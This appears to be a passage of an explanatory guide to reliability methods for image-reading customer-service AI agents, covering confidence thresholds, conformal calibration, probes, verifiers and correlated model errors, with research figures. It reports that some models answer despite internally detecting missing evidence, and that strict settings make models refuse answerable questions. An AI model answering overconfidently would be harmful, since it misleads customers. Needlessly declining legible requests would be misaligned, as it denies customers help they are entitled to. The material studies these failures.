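| Lowest confidence answered | Questions added | Wrong among those added | Coverage | Risk |
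|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 4 | 40% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 300 | 12 | 70% | 2.3% |
| 70% | 200 | 36 | 90% | 5.8% |
| No limit | 100 | 48 | 100% | 10.0% |

A shop that only wanted to keep risk below 6% would choose the 70% threshold. But 18% of the 200 answers added at that step are wrong. If a wrong answer costs $120, as in the earlier refund example, each of those answers costs $21.60 on average, compared with $6 for a handover. The overall risk stays below 6% only because the first 700 answers are so accurate.

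### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for one. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) did this with GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus in *Know What You do Not Know*. They added noise, blur or compression to photos at five severity levels and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. On easy questions, the models' average confidence was higher than their accuracy at every level, and heavy noise widened the gap most. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4V correctly named an ear tag with 95% confidence. When the photo had some noise added, it reported nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

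Compression, which customers' photos often undergo, barely affected calibration on the easy questions but clearly worsened it on the hard ones. All three models are now old, and more recent results for text are better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked frontier models 200 multiple-choice questions without images, and two of the models gave more accurate confidence estimates than the human tester. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, so a shop should measure calibration again when it changes models.

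Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a way to do this for vision-language models using 12,000 visual reasoning problems. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that the method reduced calibration error but didn't make stated confidence a better indicator of whether the model had seen and reasoned correctly. Confidence was most weakly linked to whether the model had seen the image correctly. A model could get this result by learning how often it is right about receipts in general, then stating the same 90% confidence for a sharp receipt and a smudged one.

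### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Software can also use the average probability of the tokens in an answer as a confidence score. One weakness is that this score also reflects the language prior, which made "base" more likely than "rim" in the earlier kettle example.

Another problem is that the companies behind frontier models generally don't provide these probabilities (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026). *SIEVES*, theLM paper that raises this problem, tested the method on an open model, Pixel-Reasoner, with questions about small details in large photos. The model got 80% of the answers right, but the probabilities ranked its answers so poorly that it could answer only 0.2% of the questions while keeping risk at 5%.

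A third approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. One version, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If three of five readings of a receipt give 8 November and two give 3 November, the entropy is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4, or 0.97 bits. If all five agree, the entropy is zero.

Agreement works with any model, but it costs more. In Rodriguez and Rohrbach's tests, five answers cost $9.83 per 100 questions, compared with $1.85 for one. Agreement allowed the models to answer 59% of the questions about small details at 5% risk, but almost none of the questions on three other tests, with risk limits of 1%, 5% and 20%. It also can't catch a mistake that the model repeats every time, and a strong language prior tends to produce such mistakes.

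### Signals inside the model

A company that runs an open model on its own computers can also use the model's internal activations. Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) used these in *HALP* to predict hallucinations before the model generated any text. They gave eight open models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, 10,000 questions about images. GPT-4 labelled the hallucinated answers, and the researchers trained a small classifier (a probe) on each model's internal state at the end of the question.

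For seven of the eight models, the probe reached an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.94. It took 10 to 15 milliseconds to run, less than 1% of the time needed for a full reply. For the eighth model, FastVLM-7B, the same kind of probe reached only 0.61.

Even a probe with a good AUROC can cause many needless refusals. Molmo-7B hallucinated on about 13% of the questions. Its probe caught 80% of those cases, but only 54% of the questions it flagged would have led to a hallucination. Out of 1,000 questions, an agent using this probe would decline about 188, 86 of them needlessly. It would hallucinate on about 3% of the questions it answered, down from about 13% without the probe.

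These results are probably slightly optimistic, because Kogilathota and colleagues chose each threshold on the same data they used to report performance. The probes may also have learned to recognise difficult kinds of question. Hallucination rates ranged from 6% for one kind to 47% for another, so knowing the kind alone would do a good deal to help predict hallucinations. For questions about text in images, which are the closest to reading a receipt, the average AUROC was 0.86.

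### Evidence the model points to

Rodriguez and Rohrbach's own method, SIEVES, works without access to the answering model's internals. The answering model zooms in on parts of the image and returns those crops with its answer. A smaller model, the selector, then scores whether the answer is correct, whether the crops show the relevant part of the image, and whether the answer fits what they show. The confidence is a weighted sum of the three scores.

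The selector was trained on questions where the position of the relevant object was known. A set of crops counted as well placed if it contained, on average, at least 75% of each marked area. Another vision-language model labelled whether the answer fitted the crops, and people agreed with its labels in 92% of 200 cases.

The table compares SIEVES with a selector of the same size that was given the same image crops but trained only on whether answers were correct. The figures are coverage at the stated risk. Neither selector was trained on answers from o3 or Gemini 3 Pro.

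| Test | Risk allowed | o3, correctness only | o3, SIEVES | Gemini 3 Pro, correctness only | Gemini 3 Pro, SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small details in large photos | 5% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 40.7% | 95.0% |
| Diagrams, tables and aerial images | 5% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| Questions written to fool models | 10% | 3.8% | 8.2% | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| Phone photos taken by blind people | 20% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% |

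SIEVES did better in every row, but the 95% is less impressive because Gemini 3 Pro got 94% of those questions right. The selector therefore had to remove very few answers to reach 5% risk.

The last row is probably the most relevant to customer service because it uses ordinary people's phone photos. Even when one answer in five was allowed to be wrong, the models could answer only about a tenth of the questions. A current agent should do better, because both models are now old and customers who can see the screen probably take clearer pictures.

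Asking for crops costs little more than asking for the answer, since the selector adds less than one cent per 100 questions. But Rodriguez and Rohrbach used the test's correct answers to set the thresholds for all the coverage figures in the table. A shop has to choose its threshold before it knows which answers will be right.

In a harder test, the researchers chose a threshold on one set of questions and applied it unchanged to o3's answers on five other sets. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and declining scored zero. SIEVES averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions, and the simpler selector averaged 6.6. The threshold worked reasonably well on the new sets, but this result doesn't guarantee any limit on how often the agent will be wrong.

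### From a score to a guarantee

Conformal calibration supplies such a limit. It works with any score, including a badly calibrated one, because it uses the score only to rank claims. A common version has six steps:

1. Staff take a random sample of past claims and label each one supported or unsupported.
2. The system scores each claim exactly as it will in use.
3. The shop fixes a list of possible thresholds without looking at this sample.
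4. For each threshold, it counts the claims that pass and the unsupported ones among them.
5. It uses those counts to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
6. It chooses the lowest threshold with a bound within its limit. If there is none, the agent abstains on everything.

The bound in step 5 accounts for the possibility that a sample contains no errors by chance. If the true error rate is r, the probability of finding no errors in n accepted claims is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that r is below 5%, the shop needs 0.95ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes at least 59 claims with no errors. For a limit of 1%, it needs 299. If the sample contains any errors, the shop needs a larger one.

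| Unsupported claims among those accepted | Accepted claims needed for a 5% limit | Accepted claims needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These numbers include only accepted claims. If one claim in five passes the threshold, staff must label about 295 claims to get 59 accepted ones. The claims must also be independent, so ten claims about the same blurred photo can't count as ten.

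The table applies to a single threshold that the shop fixed beforehand. A shop that tries many thresholds and keeps the best is more likely to find one that passes by luck. It can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of a false pass equally among the thresholds. With 17 thresholds, the shop needs 114 accepted claims without an error to meet the 5% error limit and 580 to meet the 1% limit.

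In the invented refund example, 16 of the 700 answers above 85% confidence (2.3%) were wrong. If the shop had set that threshold before seeing the results, it could be 95% confident only that the true error rate was below about 3.5%.

### A second look at the photo

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, applied this procedure to claims about photos and found that it made models abstain a great deal. They then tested whether zooming in could recover some of the lost answers. Their basic score for a claim c about an image x is:

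s(x, c) = ℓ(c with the image) − ℓ(c with a black image)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the claim's tokens. The score is close to the per-token average of Ahmed and colleagues' evidence advantage, so it is near zero when only the language prior makes a claim likely. In one true example, removing the photo lowered the log-probability by 1.6.

The main tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, and simple claims such as "there is a kite", half of which were false. To keep errors at or below 5%, the system had to withhold 82% of 1,440 claims, even with a threshold chosen using the correct labels. With a proper guarantee on the error rate, it withheld 86% of a larger set of 3,000 claims.

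The even split between true and false claims makes the task much harder than it is in most real conversations. If half the claims are false, the agent must accept true claims at 19 times the rate of false ones to keep risk at 5%. If a fifth are false, 4.75 times the rate is enough. If only 2% are false, the agent meets the 5% limit without abstaining.

#### Why zooming breaks the guarantee

For the second look, the system scores the full photo and five overlapping crops, then keeps the highest score. A small object may be much clearer in a crop. For one photo, the score for "there is a kite" rose from 0.08 to 1.30.

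The highest of six scores is never lower than the first, so false claims have five more chances to pass the old threshold, and some will. Suppose the old threshold accepted 100 claims, 4 of them wrong, and zooming adds 50 more, 15 of them wrong. The risk rises from 4% to 19/150, or 12.7%, at the same threshold.

Xu and colleagues split their data into calibration and test halves in 300 different ways. When they zoomed in but kept the old threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in every split.

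The remedy is to zoom in on the calibration claims too and choose a new threshold from the new scores. In one illustration, this raised the threshold from 0.16 to 0.49. The kite claim passed it easily, and the guarantee held because the calibration claims and the new claims were processed the same way.

The table shows the percentage of claims the system could assert at three limits. The guarantees in the first three rows hold with 90% confidence.

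| Method | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second look | 14% | 23% | 28% |
| Zoom on every claim, new threshold | 7% | 22% | 41% |
| Zoom on borderline claims, new threshold | 6% | 32% | 42% |
| Zoom on every claim, old threshold | 47%, limit broken | 60%, limit broken | 80%, limit broken |

Zooming only on borderline claims helped at 10% and 20% but not at 5%. Part of the reason is that the system had to choose both a threshold and a definition of "borderline" from 119 combinations, which required a larger statistical correction for luck. With the same correction, the method without zooming fell to 4%.

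The same problem arises when a shop asks unsure customers for a closer photo. If the agent keeps whichever photo scores higher, the shop has to calibrate on cases where the customer could also send a second photo.

#### Claims the model makes itself

Xu and colleagues also let the model describe 1,563 photos freely and checked one object from each description. They found that 20.6% of these claims were false. At a 10% error limit, the system could assert 34% of the claims with a second look and 24% without one. It could assert none at a 5% limit and about three-quarters at a 20% limit with either method.

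The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the score worked only for some kinds of claim. For colour, counting and relative size, the score was close to chance, so the system abstained. For "left of" and "right of", it was also close to chance until the researchers compared the photo with its mirror image, where a true claim becomes false. They didn't test claims about cracks or printed dates.

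A larger model would probably separate true from false claims better. But the score requires the probability the model assigns to a given sentence, which a shop usually can't get for a frontier model. The shop could calibrate a different score, such as the one from SIEVES, in the same way.

### Models that detect missing evidence and answer anyway

A model can also decline to answer on its own, without a threshold, but several 2026 studies suggest that it often fails to do so even when it has detected that the evidence is missing.

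*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,404 pairs of simulated videos. Each pair had one video that showed how a physical event ended and one that didn't, for example because a wall hid the result or the video stopped too early. Some questions made no sense for the video, such as one about a ball of a colour that wasn't there. The table shows the results for four models, with and without an instruction to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient.

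| Model | Declined unanswerable questions, no instruction | Declined unanswerable questions, with instruction | Declined answerable questions, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-VL Think | 29% | 74% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 25.6% |

The instruction helped the first three models a lot with little downside, and it is about the cheapest change a shop can make. The small Gemma model also improved, but in doing so it declined a quarter of the questions it could have answered. Asking for a structured reply, with separate fields for the reason and the answer, made little difference to most models.

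The typical model among the 16 detected faulty questions about four times as often as missing visual evidence. This suggests that a customer service agent may flag a product name that doesn't exist but guess at a serial number covered by a thumb in the photo.

To test whether a model's internal states reflect whether a question can be answered from a video, Pramono and colleagues trained probes on those of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. The probes separated answerable from unanswerable videos with an AUROC of up to 0.91, even on types of scene that they had not trained on. Some of this performance could come from a superficial clue, such as the presence of a wall. But when the researchers shifted the model's internal state along the direction the probes had identified, it declined more often, and when they shifted it the opposite way, it declined less often, which is better evidence that the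 signal is related to abstaining.

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, found a similar gap with ordinary photos. They removed questions whose wording gave away that they were unanswerable. When asked the remaining questions directly, three closed models declined 16.3% of the unanswerable ones on average, and eight open models declined 11.4%. When asked whether the photo contained enough information to answer, the closed models flagged 94.9% of them as unanswerable, and the open models flagged 78.0%.

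But the second prompt also made the models reject more good photos. The closed models accepted 98.0% of the answerable questions when asked directly and only 68.4% when asked to judge them first. Some of their apparent knowledge therefore comes from rejecting more questions overall. The share of correct decisions still rose from 57.2% to 81.7%, so the judgement was informative. This pattern is consistent with Miah and colleagues' finding that models reject many more unsuitable pictures when asked to classify them first.

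In some tests, models do not reliably recognise missing evidence. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on the positions of objects in hidden or misleading views. No model both declined more than 55% of the questions it should have declined and was right in more than 55% of its refusals.

#### Turning the signal into a refusal

He and Chen trained two small models to decide first whether a question was answerable and then write a reply that followed from that decision. On their own test, the smaller model's correct decisions rose from 56.7% to 86.3%. On two tests from other researchers, it got about 55 to 57% right, not much better than chance. The training seems to have taught the model to recognise one collection of unanswerable questions more than to recognise missing evidence in general.

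In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found internal features that were more active when a model abstained. They then strengthened those features while the model processed the question, without retraining it. This helped most when the question didn't match the image, and less when the question was sensible but the right answer was missing from the options. Missing evidence probably doesn't produce one universal signal, so a shop should run separate tests for missing photos, blurred photos, partly covered photos and photos of the wrong product.

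### When new cases differ from old ones

A conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means roughly that the new claims are drawn at random from the same pool as the labelled ones. This assumption can fail in a shop, where the pool of claims keeps changing.

Suppose that, in the calibration sample, 90% of the accepted claims concern clear photos and 2% of those are wrong. The other 10% concern dim photos, and 20% of those are wrong. The average risk is 3.8%. In December, more customers take pictures indoors after dark, and the share of dim photos rises to 40%. The risk rises to 9.2%, although the model's error rate on each kind of photo hasn't changed.

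An agent's confidence score won't necessarily fall enough for a fixed threshold to stop it from giving a wrong answer. In tests by Borszukovszki and colleagues, the models stayed confident as noise reduced their accuracy, so many wrong readings would still have passed such a threshold.

New products cause a similar problem. A threshold based on cracked glass kettles may not suit a new line of enamel ones, where the usual damage is chipping. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested three families of models that match images to labels but don't write replies. Their conformal method gives each image a list of possible labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time.

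They calibrated it on photos of 1,000 kinds of object and then tested it on sketches of the same objects. The lists contained the right label about 86% of the time. On photos chosen because they fool classifiers, the figure fell to between 65% and 82%, depending on the model.

Changes to the software matter too. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examined eight small language models, keeping the questions the same but changing the models' settings after calibration. The settings were temperature, which controls how random the wording is, and quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. Tests that used the same settings for calibration and deployment substantially overstated how reliable the models would be after a change. A shop that buys its model from a vendor may never hear about such a change.

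One partial remedy is to give more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new question. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that this brought the method closer to its target on text questions from unfamiliar subjects. Reweighting can't do much for a product unlike anything in the sample. The shop needs new labels for such a product, and until it has them, the agent should probably hand over more of those cases.

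### An average can hide a group of customers

Even when conditions stay the same, the guarantee limits only the average error rate across all accepted claims. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 accepted claims, 900 for customers with recent phones and 100 for customers whose old phones take poor photos. If it gets 18 wrong in the first group and 22 in the second, the overall error rate is 4% and the shop meets a 5% limit. But the error rate is 2% for customers with recent phones and 22% for those with old ones.

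Sharma and Dutta found such gaps between object types. The average for sketches was 86%, but 10 to 12% of object types were below 70%, which would almost never happen by chance if the method worked equally well for all types. For the worst types, the list never contained the right label. Results on the original photos barely predicted which types would fail.

Making the whole system more cautious worked poorly. Raising the target from 90% to 99.9% still left one model at only 31% on its worst type, and the average list grew to 453 of the 1,000 possible labels. Separate thresholds for each type helped on ordinary photos but didn't carry over to sketches. Only new labels for every type of sketch made a large difference.

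A shop can calibrate separately for each group it cares about, but each group needs its own sample. With 20 groups, a 5% limit on the error rate requires at least 1,180 accepted claims in total, even if none of them is wrong. The shop needs more to be 95% confident about all 20 groups at once. No method can guarantee the error rate for every possible photo and question without further assumptions.

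To lower the risk for customers with old phones from 22% to 5% by using a separate threshold, the agent would have to decline many more of their questions. These customers would get fewer wrong answers but wait for staff more often, so the shop should compare both coverage and risk between groups.

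## Checking a drafted answer against the picture

An agent can check each claim in its draft against the photo before sending the reply, then keep, correct or remove the claim. This preserves true claims that the agent would lose if it declined every doubtful one. The check requires a verifier, which is often another vision-language model with similar weaknesses.

### The kettle reply, claim by claim

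Suppose the agent drafts this reply about the cracked kettle: "Your glass kettle has a crack at the rim and another across the base. The receipt is dated 3 November, so the 30 days are over." The verifier splits the draft into claims, decides which ones can be checked against the photos, and gathers evidence for each of those.

| Claim | Evidence | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photo shows a glass kettle | An object detector, which draws a box around each object of a named kind, and a fresh question about the material | One kettle, made of glass | Accept |
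| It has a crack at the rim | An enlarged crop of the rim | A crack | Accept |
| It has a crack across the base | An enlarged crop of the base, and the question "Is the base intact?" | An intact base | Withhold |
| The receipt is dated 3 November | A text reader, which turns printed characters into text | 8 November | Correct |
| The 30 days are over | Nothing in the photos | None | Check against the shop's rules |

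Each step can go wrong. When splitting the draft, the verifier may miss that one statement depends on another. If it corrects the date to 8 November but keeps the rest of the sentence, the reply still refuses a valid claim, but for a reason that makes no sense. The verifier may also accept a photo as evidence for something the photo can't show, such as the state of the heating element.

The evidence used to check an answer can also be wrong. Shrinking a photo can erase a hairline crack, and text-recognition software can confuse an 8 with a 3, just as the agent did. The wording of a new question matters too, because models often accept false assumptions in the questions they are asked.

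Finally, the verifier can remove a true claim. If it misses the thin crack at the rim, it will delete the one statement that entitles the customer to a refund, which is worse for this customer than leaving in the invented crack across the base.

### Woodpecker and the claims it removed

*Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that uses existing models without extra training. GPT-3.5 picks out the main objects in a draft and writes questions about them. An object detector checks whether each object is in the picture and counts how many there are, while a version of BLIP-2 answers questions about colour, position and actions. Another model turns the answers into plain statements, and GPT-3.5 rewrites the draft to match them. The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar system that writes several captions, checks them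 with detectors and merges them into one.

Yin and colleagues tested Woodpecker on 300 questions from POPE. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Model | Present objects confirmed, before → after (of 150) | Absent objects wrongly confirmed, before → after (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 126 → 118 | 18 → 5 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 142 → 117 | 106 → 8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 52 → 116 | 38 → 10 |

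For LLaVA, the check removed 13 false claims but also 8 true ones, so its accuracy rose only from 86.0% to 87.7%. All three models ended up with nearly the same scores, although they started far apart, so the final answers came mostly from the detector. Such a check helps a weak model a lot, but it could worsen the answers of a model that is more accurate than its verifier.

The benefit also depended on the kind of claim. On another test, marked out of 200, LLaVA's score rose from 78 to 155 for colour and from 95 to 160 for counting, but only from 53 to 55 for position. Yin and colleagues suspect that BLIP-2 is poor at judging position and that GPT-3.5 has trouble interpreting the detector's coordinates.

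The instructions to GPT-3.5 rule out questions about parts of a draft that include words such as "maybe" or "likely". The check would therefore miss an invented crack if the agent wrote that there may be one.

### Asking the same model again

The simplest verifier is the model that wrote the draft. It could catch an error if it had the right information but didn't use it, which seems to be common. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, used small probes to look inside two models for information about objects and their colour, material or shape. They estimate that this information was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with cautious lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. A more direct question might get the model to use some of it. In the remaining cases the model never encoded the detail, so asking again about the same image is unlikely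 to help, though an enlarged crop might.

How the second question is asked makes a large difference. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste tested this in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) with 2,079 questions about pictures and documents, about half of which they had altered so that they had no reliable answer. On the 553 picture questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 60.6% of the answerable ones right when it never declined to answer. The table shows the results of three ways of getting it to check itself.

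| Method | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Answer ten times, decline if no answer has a majority | 49.0% | 17.3% |
| Estimate the chance that its answer is right, decline if low | 29.3% | 84.9% |
| Consider whether the evidence is there, then answer | 64.3% | 62.8% |

Asking about the evidence worked best and needed only one pass. Using the ten answers to decide when to abstain did worse than abstaining at random on the study's overall measure, probably because the model often repeated the same wrong answer.

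#### A reasoner and a verifier

Madhusudhan and colleagues also gave the two jobs to separate agents built on the same model. The reasoner proposes an answer and explains it, and the verifier approves it or replaces it with "I don't know". The table gives results for the document questions, which are the closest to receipts. Each cell shows the percentage of answerable questions answered correctly, then the percentage of unanswerable ones declined.

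| Model | Alone | Alone, with a strongly worded instruction to decline | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.3 / 17.0 | 64.6 / 71.2 | 46.2 / 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9 / 2.0 | 61.2 / 53.5 | 55.8 / 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 58.2 / 3.6 | 59.8 / 37.9 | 45.0 / 64.4 |

The verifier caught many more unanswerable questions than the model did alone, but it also discarded good answers. Across all setups, it overruled the reasoner in 27 to 52% of cases. The instruction gave much of the same benefit without a second agent and with little loss of accuracy.

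Almost half of these questions were unanswerable, which favours a strict verifier. If only one in ten were unanswerable, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would make the right decision 65% of the time with the instruction and 50% with the verifier. The figures would be 60% and 57% for GPT-5, and 58% and 47% for Qwen. A shop might still prefer the verifier for refunds, because a wrong answer costs it much more than a needless handover.

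Letting the two agents discuss an answer for up to three rounds did not help overall. GPT-5's accuracy on answerable document questions rose from 55.8% to 60.1%, but it declined to answer only 48.9% of the unanswerable ones, down from 69.4%. Extra rounds may give the reasoner more chances to produce an answer the verifier accepts.

### Training a model to check itself

A model can also learn to check each phrase as it writes. In *Generate, but Verify*, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) trained models on 6.8 million question-answer pairs, 2.9 million of which contained a deliberate error. A special marker after each key phrase showed whether the picture supported it.

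When the trained model writes a reply, software monitors the probability of the "unsupported" marker. If the probability exceeds a threshold (0.3% for the LLaVA models), the model returns to the last phrase that passed and tries again, choosing its words more randomly. It may also get a hint about the suspect phrase. After ten failed attempts, it goes back to the previous sentence boundary. After 50 attempts in total, it stops and delivers the text with a notice that it found an error it could not fix.

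The method, called REVERSE, gave these results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on a set of photos to describe:

| Method | Descriptions with a hallucination | Objects in the photo that the description mentions |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Woodpecker | 30.4% | 48.9% |
| REVERSE, standard threshold | 30.4% | 52.2% |
| REVERSE, strict threshold (0.03%) | 10.2% | 26.9% |

At the standard threshold, REVERSE removed as many hallucinations as Woodpecker and kept more of the true content. The improvement came from the retries, since training alone left the hallucination rate at 36.3%. The strict threshold reduced hallucinations much further, but the descriptions also mentioned only about half as many real objects.

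A separate question-answering test shows the same trade-off. With the strict threshold, the model handled 58.8% of the questions that lacked necessary information, up from 10.7%, but its accuracy on questions about hard-to-see details fell from 39.5% to 18.7%. A shop that used the strict threshold would see fewer invented dates, but its agent would more often tell customers that it can't read a legible receipt.

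Even with the check, the model averaged 32.3% on the questions, far below GPT-4o (63.2%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (77.9%) without it, and both of those models are now old. A shop with a weak model should probably replace it before adding a verifier.

### Adding a different model

*Improving VQA Reliability* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured what a second model adds to self-checking. The system it describes won a 2025 competition in which models had to answer questions about photos and decline the ones they would get wrong. Qwen2-VL-7B writes the answer, and two small classifiers use that model's internal state to estimate whether the answer is right. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then looks at the photo, the question and the answer. Its score is the probability it gives to the word "correct".

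The researchers trained two versions of this second model on labelled answers from the first. For one version, they adjusted only the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model, and for the other they adjusted the language model too.

| Parts of the system | Coverage at 0.5% risk |
|---|---|
| One classifier on the answering model's internal state | 37.8% |
| Both classifiers | 37.9% |
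| Both classifiers and one version of the second model | 43.1% |
| Both classifiers and both versions | 45.7% |

The extra classifier added almost nothing, because it read the same internal state as the first. The second model added more than five points, even though it answered only 76% of such questions correctly on a validation set, against 83% for the first model, so judging an answer may be easier than producing one.

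However, some of the gain may come from training the second model on many labelled examples of the first one's mistakes. The two models also belong to the same family, so the experiment can't show how much a less closely related model would add.

### What a second check is worth

The usual argument for a verifier is that its miss rate multiplies the draft error rate. If 5% of drafts are wrong and the verifier misses 20% of the errors, only 1% of replies go out wrong. This assumes the verifier is equally likely to catch every error, including the kinds it would make itself.

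Suppose instead that half the errors lie in a shared blind spot, such as a blurred digit that both models read as a 3, and the verifier misses all of those. Then 2.5% of the replies are wrong because of the blind spot and another 0.5% because of ordinary misses, so 3% get through. With e for the share of drafts that are wrong, b for the share of errors in the blind spot and m for the miss rate on the rest:

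share of replies that go out wrong = e × (b + (1 − b) × m)

False alarms add to the cost. The table assumes that the verifier also flags 10% of correct drafts and that every flagged draft goes to staff who never make mistakes. It uses the costs from the earlier refund example, $120 for a wrong answer and $6 for a handover.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Errors that get through | Correct drafts flagged | Handovers | Total cost |
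|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 0 | 0 | $6,000 |
| Independent verifier | 10 | 95 | 135 | $2,010 |
| Verifier with a shared blind spot | 30 | 95 | 115 | $4,290 |
| Two verifiers with the same blind spot | 26 | 181 | 205 | $4,350 |

Even the verifier with a blind spot saves more than it costs here. Adding a second one with the same blind spot loses money, because it catches only four more errors and nearly doubles the false alarms. For questions where a mistake costs only $10, no verifier in the table is worth using, since the errors would cost $500 in total and the handovers at least $690.

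A shop can avoid overrating its verifier by testing it on the agent's own mistakes. In the blind-spot example, the verifier would miss 60% of these mistakes but only 20% of other errors, such as false claims that staff had planted in correct replies.

### How far models' errors coincide

The largest measurements of shared errors between models come from text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to another. When two models were both wrong on the first set, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the second set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

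A verifier can answer the question itself and approve the draft if the two answers match. An error then passes only if the verifier makes the same mistake. For example, if the verifier is wrong on half of the questions that the agent gets wrong, and their answers match in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, 30% of the agent's errors pass. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model to grade others. The grader marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself.

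Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which is a problem for a business that wants to pair two of the most accurate ones. When one vision-language model and a related text-only model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

Some pairs of models share far fewer errors than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. Across four pairs answering hard science questions, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. A low share can also mean that one model is much weaker, so a shop should compare the models' accuracy as well.

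#### Errors about pictures

Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, studied 17 vision-language models from eight families. The correlation between two models' results, question by question, averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. A standard formula shows what this does to a vote. If n voters have an average correlation of ρ, they carry the weight of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. Five models from one family, with a correlation of 0.67, are worth about 1.4. By a related measure, all 17 models together had the weight of 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, depending on the test.

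These correlations probably overstate how much the models' blind spots overlap. Some questions are hard for every model, and two models that both fail may give different wrong answers, a difference that a verifier could notice. The evidence is also mixed. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low error correlations between vision-language models with different designs on college-level questions, and high correlations only between models with the same design.

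However, *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained models ignore the image and confidently choose the same wrong answer. A shared language prior would explain this, since models trained on similar text tend to favour the same answers. A specialised detector or text reader may be a better check than a second vision-language model because it doesn't write its answer by predicting likely sentences, although it still has to work from the same blurred photo.

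### Panels

Several verifiers can also vote as a panel. In theory, a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters join, if each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. In Bugaud's main test, a vote of all 17 models, weighted by accuracy, got 86.7% right, while the best single model got 86.3%. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was usually right but the majority outvoted it every time.

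Giving each model family a single vote recovered 26% of the answers in that group, but it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on a much larger group of easy questions, which cancelled the gain. A trained program that weighed the candidate answers by which models supported them did better, adding 0.7 points on the main test and 2.5 on another.

A panel of models can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a text-only test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that answered wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

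The rule for combining verdicts matters as much as the number of verifiers. Suppose two independent verifiers each approve 20% of incorrect drafts and reject 10% of correct ones. If both must approve a draft, 4% of incorrect drafts pass, but 19% of correct drafts fail. If one approval is enough, only 1% of correct drafts fail, but 36% of incorrect drafts pass.

In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) used the lenient rule to check 8,386 pairs of replies about images for use in training. One reply in each pair was meant to be better, and two models judged whether it was. They rejected 568 pairs. After the researchers added two worked examples to the instructions, the same models rejected 1,254. Nobody compared the verdicts with human judgements, so it isn't clear which instructions led to more accurate ones. A shop that changes the instructions for a verifier should therefore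 measure the verifier's misses and false alarms again.

Correcting errors was harder than finding them. A second model rewrote most of the rejected replies, and a third model approved 52% of the rewrites under the original instructions and 70% under the longer ones. Without that last check, many failed corrections would have been accepted.

### Verifiers that favour their own work

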